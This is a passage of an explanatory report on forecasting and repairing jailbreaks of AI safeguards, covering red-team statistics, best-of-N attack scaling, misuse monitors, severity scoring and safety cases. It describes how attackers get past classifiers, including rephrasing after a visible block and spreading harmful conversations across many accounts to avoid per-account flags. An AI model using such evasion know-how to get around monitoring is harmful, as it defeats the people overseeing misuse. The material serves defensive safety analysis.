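Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are for and said the classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience. If Anthropic later permitted requests that counted as bypasses in June, the number of reported bypasses could fall without the classifiers becoming harder to beat. The automated attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covered ten categories of harm, so their overall success rates don't establish how strong the cybersecurity classifiers are.

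### Weighing the evidence

These cases can't show how often tests before release succeed or fail, because there are too few of them and Anthropic supplied most of the figures. A developer that publishes its testing hours and failures gives outsiders more to criticise than one that publishes neither, so a longer public list of jailbreaks doesn't mean a company's safeguards are worse.

Nearly everyone who described the Fable 5 dispute had something at stake. Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, officials had to justify an unprecedented order, and jailbreakers gain reputation or money from their finds. Amazon had a reason to keep quiet because it had invested in Anthropic. Its decision to report the bypass therefore suggests that its concern was sincere, but not that it was justified. Moussouris is a useful witness because she had read the report, although Anthropic gave it to her.

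Unreported failures are the hardest to account for. After Pliny's claim, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. This finding makes widespread, obvious misuse unlikely. It is weaker evidence against misuse by a skilled attacker whose requests looked harmless enough to get past the classifiers, because the same requests might also look harmless in a review.

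## Estimating future failures from a limited test

Suppose red teamers attack a safeguard for 1,000 hours, roughly the length of the public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards, and never succeed. Their success rate may still be above zero, because attackers with a low rate will often fail for 1,000 hours. But the test limits how high the rate is likely to be.

If attackers succeed at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of no success in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

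λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 hours of attacks without a success give a 95% upper bound of about 0.003 successes an hour. If attackers spend 100,000 hours on the system after release, that rate would give them 300 successes. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test is too short to rule out 300.

To show that the expected number of failures is below one, the developer would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about 150 people working full time for a year. In general, the test has to last three times as long as all the attacks it is meant to cover combined.

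OpenAI uses the same arithmetic for conversations. In a sample of 100,000, a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Conversations cost far less to generate than expert hours, so a developer can set a much smaller upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary use than for skilled attack.

A clean test is also weak evidence that the next one will be clean. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). After 1,000 clean hours, that is 50% for the next 1,000 and about 1% for the next 100,000. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate would calculate a higher chance.

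### How adaptation breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that the success rate is constant, each hour is independent of the others, and later attackers are as skilled as the testers. Attackers who adapt can break all three assumptions.

The rate of successful attacks rises if attackers learn from their failures. If it grows in proportion to the total hours they have already spent, the same 1,000 hours without a successful attack are compatible with about 30,600 successes in the next 100,000 hours, compared with 300 if the rate is constant.

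Hours of testing are not independent when people spend many of them on the same idea. Ten red teamers who each spend 100 hours on a different idea have tested only ten ideas, and if all ten fail, the test still can't rule out that about 26% of such ideas would work. After release, attackers' hours are also not independent, because attackers share what they find.

Differences in skill can also push the number of successes past the bound. Suppose no top experts take part in the test, but they account for 5% of the 100,000 later hours and succeed once every ten hours. They alone would succeed 500 times. Similarly, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak for one version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after participants in a bounty had found none.

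### Estimating what a search has missed

The rule of three uses only the number of successes, but testers usually see much more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology, where researchers use the rare species in a sample to estimate how much they have missed. The paper studies fuzzers, which test software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, and treats each path that an input can take through the software as a species.

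The discovery probability is the chance that the next input will belong to a species nobody has seen yet. Böhme estimates it as

U = f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many others that haven't turned up at all.

In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on software that processes images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The discovery probability was therefore about 7 in a million, which meant an expected wait of a minute and a half for a new path. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. No input had crashed the software. A first crash would count as a new species, so the discovery probability is an upper bound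 on the chance that the next input causes one.

For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a bound about 30 times lower. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it measures how much new behaviour the search is still finding. A red team could use it the same way. If 40 techniques appear only once in the team's 500 successful attacks, about 8% of further successes by similar attackers should use a technique the team hasn't seen.

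Estimates of the total number of species are less reliable. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,400 possible paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408.

Böhme also forecast how much of the software's code the fuzzer would reach if it ran for longer. Most forecasts were within one percentage point. But the forecast made ten minutes into the run was that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, when it actually rose to 83.3%. The fuzzer adapts by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so one discovery can quickly lead to many more. Human attackers who build on partial successes could cause similar jumps.

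Ecologists usually extrapolate to no more than twice the sample size. Böhme cites a proof that, from a sample of size n, the number of species can't be forecast reliably beyond about ln(n) times the sample size, which is about seven times for a sample of 1,000. Using 1,000 hours of testing to predict failures over 100,000 hours of attacks is a hundredfold extrapolation.

### Forecasting the worst queries

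A model that refuses a harmful query may still answer it once in a million tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability of such an answer for each query in a test, then used the highest values to forecast how likely the model is to answer the worst query in a much larger set, so a tester can forecast failures without having seen any.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Each query with probability p gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ should follow

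ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is a straight line, so the researchers fitted it to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a 10⁻⁶ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this model it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although a test that tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

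Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a system look safer than it is.

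In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other useful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and they leave that problem for later work.

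Two papers from 2026 build on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the formula 1 − F(τ)ⁿ to calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a risk threshold τ, where F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below the threshold. If one query in 1,000 exceeds it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will do so is 63%. The formula worked well when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, but the predicted set was only a little over twice the size of the test set and came from the same dataset. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* keeps the forecasting method fixed and trains AI agents so that the method forecasts their failures more accurately. It also warns that deliberately causing many failures to measure them can be dangerous if the failures are severe.

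### Success after many attempts

Attackers can also make many attempts at the same request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds roughly follows a power law:

−ln(share) = a × N^(−b).

The left side then shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. If attackers succeed on 40% of requests within 100 attempts and 60% within 1,000, the formula predicts 75% within 10,000 and 85% within 100,000.

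The researchers fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the final success rate was high.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by differences between requests. Easy requests succeed early, and the ones that remain are increasingly hard. If the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the share still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard. After n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

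share(N) = 1 − [1 − share(n)] × (n/N)^α.

If attackers have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 attempts, so attackers would have succeeded on about 84% of requests.

Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 attempts from 100, using three kinds of attack on two models and two ways of judging success. Their average error was 1.66 points. A simpler method, which estimated each request's success probability separately, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it assigns zero probability of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts.

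The ranking of attacks by success rate can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that success does not follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

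These forecasts assume that attempts are independent, so they describe an attacker who keeps trying without learning. This assumption seems to fit automated attacks on weak models better than attacks on strong ones, where retrying rarely works. Feng and colleagues also caution that their fitted values apply only to the requests and attacks used to fit them.

### When attackers' tools improve

A forecast based on today's attackers will become outdated as their tools improve. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models make better attackers, and fitted a formula for how quickly attackers improve with capability. They measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each attacking model up to 25 attempts at each harmful request.

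The formula uses the logit, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches a share between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For the typical target in the study,

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

Against a target that scores 80% on the knowledge test, an attacker that scores 70% should succeed on about 15% of requests, and one that scores 90% on about 65%. A developer who tested with the weaker attacker before release would see the success rate more than quadruple once the stronger one became available, even if the system hadn't changed.

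The formula also implies that an attacker who doesn't improve will do worse against each new generation of models. The researchers assigned human red teamers a score of 89.8%. By the formula, a person with that score would succeed on about 11% of requests to a model that scores 95%, and on under 1% of requests to one that scores 99%. This forecast is probably too optimistic for defenders because it treats human ability as fixed, when people can use AI models to help them attack and can apply what they learn on one request to the next.

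A curve fitted to one family of open models also predicted results well for closed models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected for their capability, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The formula may also fail for models trained specifically to attack, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, because a general knowledge test doesn't measure the effects of that training.

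AISI found almost no relationship between capability and robustness. In data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards. This is compatible with the Panfilov curve if the curve describes models with similar safety training, whereas the models in the competition differed widely in theirs. Developers should therefore not assume that a more capable model is safer.

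### A forecast checked after release

The forecasts above were checked against further laboratory data, but OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model before release to see how often it behaves badly.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without seeing the outcome, which is a stricter test than fitting a method to known results. OpenAI reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

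The method was less useful when little changed. For larger changes, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. For smaller changes, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. The estimates can be wrong because users' conversations change or the simulation doesn't match the real product.

These forecasts cover ordinary conversations, in which most users aren't looking for weaknesses in the model. To check a forecast of attacks in the same way, a developer would have to publish it before release and later count the successful attacks, including those nobody reported.

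### Expert hours as a measure

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so it compared systems by how long experts took to find one. That time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two tested models released six months apart.

The factor of 40 is very uncertain because it comes from one search on each system. If successes arrive at random at a constant rate, the time to the first one varies so much that the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of cases. A 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to almost 1,600. There is other evidence that the second system was stronger, since the experts broke the first with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the second.

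The result also can't be generalised to all AI systems. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found safeguards in other areas much easier to break. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

Later figures are hard to add to the series. Anthropic's average of 27 hours per universal jailbreak for one of its newer classifiers leaves out failed searches. AISI needed a few hours with Fable 5, but it had the easier goal of getting answers to single requests. To show a trend, a tester would have to keep the goal, the attackers' skill and their tools the same.

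Failed searches also belong in the record, because counting only successful ones underestimates the time needed to find a jailbreak. If 1,000 hours of searching produce no jailbreak, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average. Reporting this result as if a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours may overestimate the time needed.

Expert hours measure the cost of discovering an attack, and the next person to use the same attack may need only minutes.

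### The honeymoon after release

If vulnerabilities were discovered at a constant rate, a quiet period after release would be a good guide to the following months. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested this assumption on 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems and web browsers. It compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

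In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the time from the first vulnerability to the second. The median first interval was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. With a constant discovery rate, the first interval would be longer in about half of releases and the median ratio would be 1. The researchers call the quiet period after release the honeymoon effect.

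Users report the most obvious faults in ordinary software soon after release, and discoveries slow down as developers fix them. Discoveries of vulnerabilities instead start slowly and then speed up, because attackers have to study a system before they can exploit it. The first discovery may also give them tools for finding the next, or attract other attackers.

Clark and colleagues found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions of the software. These probably weren't especially easy to find, since nobody had found them earlier. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for vulnerabilities in new code as for those carried over from earlier versions, which suggests familiarity with old code helps attackers.

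The effect depends on leaving out vulnerabilities that were already public when the new version came out, about a fifth of those carried over from earlier versions. Including them cuts the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1, which removes the honeymoon for the typical release. The study also dates each vulnerability by its public report, so attackers may have known about some much earlier.

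The study suggests that a first month without reported failures does not prove that a test of an AI safeguard was right. But the study is a poor guide to how long such a period will last, because attackers can try methods from earlier models within minutes. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported their bypass of Fable 5 two days after its release.

### New kinds of attack

All these methods extrapolate from the attacks that testers tried. Böhme notes that the statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its rules for changing them. Similarly, a thousand hours of testing with typed requests gives no upper bound on how often attacks hidden in images will succeed. The discovery probability accounts for unseen techniques, but only those that the same search would eventually find.

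Panfilov and colleagues compared four kinds of attack and found that the stronger ones shifted the curve, so that an attacker could succeed against a target further above its own level. A newly invented method could therefore make forecasts too low for many models at once, even if no attacking model had become more capable.

Searching deliberately for failures can reveal attacks that random sampling would miss, but Jones and colleagues point out that testers may search in the wrong place. For example, nothing in the Go programs' record against strong human players suggested the attack that later let a person beat them without a computer's help.

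## Finding and repairing failures after release

No test finds every attack, so a developer also needs a way to handle attacks discovered after release. When someone notices a bypass, the developer judges how serious it is, builds a fix, checks that the fix doesn't block too many harmless requests, and deploys it. Attackers then look for another bypass. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that their effectiveness might change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and said it would keep checking whether the safeguards were still sufficient.

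### How much of the time a system is open

Suppose a developer takes R days to repair a known bypass, and attackers then take F days to find the next one. A bypass is open for R days out of every R + F, so the share of time for which the system is exposed is

R / (R + F).

| Time to repair | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 25% |
| 3 days | 9% | 50% |
| 14 days | 32% | 82% |

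Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the repair time helps exactly as much as doubling the time attackers need.

The formula assumes that attackers start searching only after a repair. If they search continuously and find bypasses at random, on average one every F days, the share of time with at least one bypass open is 1 − e^(−R/F). When repairs take three days (R = 3), this share is 9.5% instead of 9% if F is 30, and 63% instead of 50% if F is 3.

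A bigger problem is that R counts only the time after the developer learns of the bypass. If attackers have used the bypass for 20 days by then, it is open for 23 days in all, and the share rises from 9% to 23/53, or 43%. Bypasses the developer never notices are left out, so the formula gives a lower bound on exposure. A developer with poor monitoring could calculate a lower exposure than one with good monitoring.

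The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms during that time. The cause was not an attack but a setting meant only for internal use, which had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The number of exchanges isn't evidence of misuse. Even a one-day repair would barely have shortened the eleven-month gap.

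### Noticing a bypass

Bug bounties can alert a developer to a bypass before anyone uses it for harm. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report cybersecurity jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response*, a study of how to repair safeguards from a few examples, that developers are especially likely to learn of jailbreaks in time if most people who discover them mean no harm and use methods similar to those of people who intend harm.

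If nine honest people search for every malicious one, and each is equally likely to find a given bypass first, an honest searcher will find it first 90% of the time. That advantage shrinks if attackers look in places the bounty doesn't reward, or if honest finders prefer to publish or sell what they find.

Developers can monitor real use for bypasses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations. After every reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This step takes little extra compute because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory.

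Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority cases. These rates measure agreement with the classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs, and that Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, whose blind spots it may share.

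A 1% false positive rate is high when misuse is rare. If 100 of a million conversations involve misuse, the monitor flags about 78 of them along with 10,000 harmless ones. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. If false flags were independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations would have a 0.1% chance of getting three or more, while an account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags on average. In practice, though, some honest users, such as security researchers, will set off the monitor repeatedly.

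Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, the monitor found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. This is strong evidence that the monitor finds serious misuse, but it also suggests how much misuse can accumulate before anyone acts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company used them to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so we can't tell from them what share of misuse it catches.

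The monitor works much less well as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tested it that way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see at once which message had triggered a block and rephrase it. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, much as Facebook hid its reactions from phishers, but the harmful answer has already gone out by the time anyone reviews the flag.

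### Misuse that no single account reveals

An attacker who spreads 20 harmful conversations over 20 accounts gets at most one flag on each, so counting flags by account would reveal nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company keeps data because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each interaction and immediately discards it can't connect them. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage with Fable 5, but it would still be hard to connect two steps of an attack that took place two months apart.

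Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model that stored their data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets them keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, without requiring an Anthropic employee to read it. The flags go to the customer, who now needs staff to review them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the system had entered public beta. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy about a month before Anthropic announced its own.

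This is better for detection than storing nothing, and a bank has good reason to act on a flag showing that someone has stolen its credentials. But it leaves part of the repair cycle to the customer. If the customer's staff close the case without telling Anthropic how the attacker got past the safeguards, Anthropic may not know what to repair, and the same bypass keeps working elsewhere. Connecting misuse across customers is also harder when each reviews its own flags.

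### Judging how serious it is

A developer with several open bypasses has to decide which to repair first. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was largely about severity, since both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got something out of the model. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

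- capability gain, which is another name for uplift
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The assessor rates a jailbreak with no capability gain CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which the assessor may raise for reasons such as a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, or a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

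Capability gain depends on what other tools attackers have at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to identify Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found it then, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the vulnerability, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Accounting for other tools makes the scale more useful than a count of jailbreaks, but the assessor has to know what those tools can do.

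A technique's discoverability score can change overnight, because it is zero if the technique took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and the maximum if the technique is public. Ordinary software gives some idea of how quickly attackers react to publication. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 software vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and found that attacks on 36% of them began within a day of publication and on another 27% within a week. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, and its figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody exploited. Still, a developer who puts off fixing a confidential jailbreak because its score is low may have very little time to fix it once it leaks.

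The proposal is a draft, covers only cybersecurity and doesn't tie its levels to repair deadlines. Developers would also usually score jailbreaks of their own models, and low scores are convenient for them.

### Learning from a few examples

The quickest repair is to block the exact prompt someone reported, but an attacker can get around this by changing a few words. Peng and colleagues tested whether a defence could learn a whole class of jailbreaks from one or a few cases. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a separate classifier that screened users' requests. For each kind, another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed example, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers used these imitations and harmless requests to update five defences.

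The best method was to retrain the classifier. After one example of each kind of jailbreak, the success rate of new attempts fell by a factor of more than 240, and the rate for variants that the researchers had held back fell by a factor of more than 15. A success rate of 60% would therefore fall to about 0.25% for the original techniques and 4% for the variants. Retraining with imitations of the examples left an average success rate of about 1.3% over both sets, compared with 12% without the imitations.

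Another method had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. It cut the success rate of the original techniques by a factor of more than 15, but lost much more of its advantage against the variants. A developer who tested a repair only on the reported technique might therefore choose a method that attackers can easily get around.

Even the result for variants comes from a static test, in which no attacker could study the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer makes its repairs may find ways to exploit the method. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, which may be the hardest step in practice.

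Later studies tried to automate that step. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, first tested a fixed version of Llama Guard, a widely used classifier. It caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways it hadn't seen in training. Their own classifier treats a request as a possible new attack if it looks very different from the training data, then retrains on it. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, though the slowest case took 38. Its F1 score on familiar requests stayed at about 85%.

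Searching for unusual requests catches new attacks only if they look unusual. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that a harmful request on a new subject may be written in ordinary language. They describe a repair system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used on a commercial product since April 2026. The system looks for unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar wording. Sangfor also collects new attacks from customers, its red team, research papers and security forums. After a person confirms a failure, language models write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier.

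The new system took 16 to 24 hours to handle each new threat and needed about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took between a few days and a couple of weeks. If attackers need 30 days to find the next bypass, cutting the response time from 14 days to one would reduce exposure from 32% of the time to 3%. The new system could also handle more threats. It faced 15 in its first two months and dealt with 14 of them without further help. The manual team could handle only three or four a month, so it would have fallen behind by about eight.

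These results come from a real product, so they are more persuasive than a benchmark alone. But the 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat, and the system needs at least 30 examples to start. Ming and colleagues also count a threat as dealt with once the updated classifier is good enough to deploy, so the figure doesn't show how long attackers then took to find a way round it.

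A developer can also look for examples before attackers use them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that periodically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to its knowledge. This should help against attackers who copy published methods, but not against those who keep new methods secret. The classifier in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continually against an attacking program that develops its own strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks, but the Go experiments are a reason to test it against a newly trained attacker before trusting that result.

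### What each repair does to other users

A repair can always block more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Ming and colleagues try to prevent this by pairing harmful training examples with harmless ones on the same subject. When they taught the classifier to block help with gambling, for example, they included requests for material that discourages gambling, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to block the whole subject. They also found that a classifier facing an unfamiliar threat tends either to block too much or to miss too much, so they choose training examples that correct whichever tendency it shows.

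Peng and colleagues found that all five of their methods increased refusals of harmless requests, but by an amount they considered acceptable. Retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase. The test probably understates this increase somewhat, as the researchers acknowledge, because its harmless requests came from the same collection of chats as those used for retraining.

Small increases in the share of harmless requests blocked add up over many repairs. If each repair blocks another 0.05% of harmless requests, 40 repairs block about 2%, which is 20,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million harmless ones. A developer who tests each repair separately might approve all 40. Removing old repairs is also risky because attackers can return to old methods, as spammers seem to have done when SpamAssassin dropped some of its rules. Retraining can weaken earlier protection,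 as it did for some malware detectors, so each new version needs testing against old attacks too.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin is quick to introduce and may stop variants that a narrow repair would miss. But it also blocks more requests from honest users, including people who defend computer systems for a living, and the repair for the Amazon bypass added to this problem.

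### Models that a developer cannot repair

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it themselves. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a GovAI report, lists five current safeguard practices. Filtering the training data and the training that follows both change the model itself, so a downloaded copy keeps their effects, at least until someone alters it. Monitoring and access control depend on someone running the service. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights at all.

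A developer can publish a safer version later, but attackers don't have to download it. In the exposure formula, R is then infinite, and the model is exposed 100% of the time after the first bypass. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a private model.

A downloadable model can also reduce the value of repairs elsewhere. If it gives attackers the same help as a bypass of a hosted model, they can switch to it when that bypass is closed. The bypass would rate low on Anthropic's severity scale because it would add little or no capability. That rating would be right for deciding which bypass to repair first, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become less dangerous.

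### Harm that comes before the repair

The repair cycle works well for spam because each failure does little harm and there are many failures to learn from. Suppose a bypass lets through 10,000 messages a day, and each does a penny's worth of harm by distracting its recipient. Noticing and repairing the bypass in one day instead of three would reduce the total harm from £300 to £100. But if a single use of a bypass could help someone kill thousands of people, a repair after the first use might come too late to prevent any of the harm.

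The share of time a system is exposed is less informative when attackers can wait. Suppose each bypass takes three days to repair, and attackers then need 30 days to find the next one. An attacker who tries at a random moment has a 9% chance of finding a bypass open, but one who can wait, and who hears about new bypasses soon enough, can attack during those three days.

Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when one harmful output can do great damage. They expect it to help more when an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time. A novice who needs 30 days of help with a weapon but loses access after three may get only a tenth of it. But the novice keeps those answers and can continue when the next bypass appears. An expert who needs only one missing step may finish in an afternoon.

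People may tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor first, such as getting a model to swear, which could give the developer time to fix the flaw before anyone uses it for something dangerous. This seems likely for jailbreaks that hobbyists find and share, but much less likely for an attacker who has a particular goal and a reason to stay unnoticed.

Monitors also have few examples of rare harms to learn from. Sangfor's system passes a group of unfamiliar conversations to reviewers only when the group has at least 30 members. That threshold is sensible for gambling requests, but a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon might never become part of such a group. A developer could send every flag of that kind straight to a person, but would have to accept many more false alarms. It would also have to get most of its examples from red teams and bounties, because the monitor needs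 to catch these attempts before 30 real ones have occurred.

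## What a safety case can claim about adapting attackers

A developer who has tested a model, set up monitoring and planned for repairs still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The table gives an invented example for a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon.

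| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next month, the chatbot will add less than an agreed amount of expected harm |
| Argument | Getting past the safeguards takes so long that few attackers will persist |
| Evidence | Skilled red teamers needed an average of 40 hours for each useful answer |
| Assumption | Real attackers are no better at this than the red teamers |
| Defeating condition | Someone publishes a universal jailbreak |

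The last row is useful because a developer can watch for published jailbreaks, but nobody can directly observe the skill of all future attackers.

### Failures that someone is looking for

Engineers have long written safety cases for machines that fail at random. If a pump breaks down once in 10,000 hours, it will probably break down about as often next year, and a second pump helps because both will rarely fail at once. An attacker instead looks for the conditions that cause a failure and then repeats them. If one input in a billion defeats a filter, the filter will rarely fail on random inputs, but an attacker who knows such an input can defeat it on every attempt.

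Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* where the comparison between layered safeguards and backup components fails. Standard reliability methods, like ordinary tests of classifiers, assume a fixed distribution of inputs, but attackers can change their inputs after seeing the defence. A safety case for a safeguard therefore has to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to cause a failure and state how long that estimate will hold.

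### From red-team hours to expected harm

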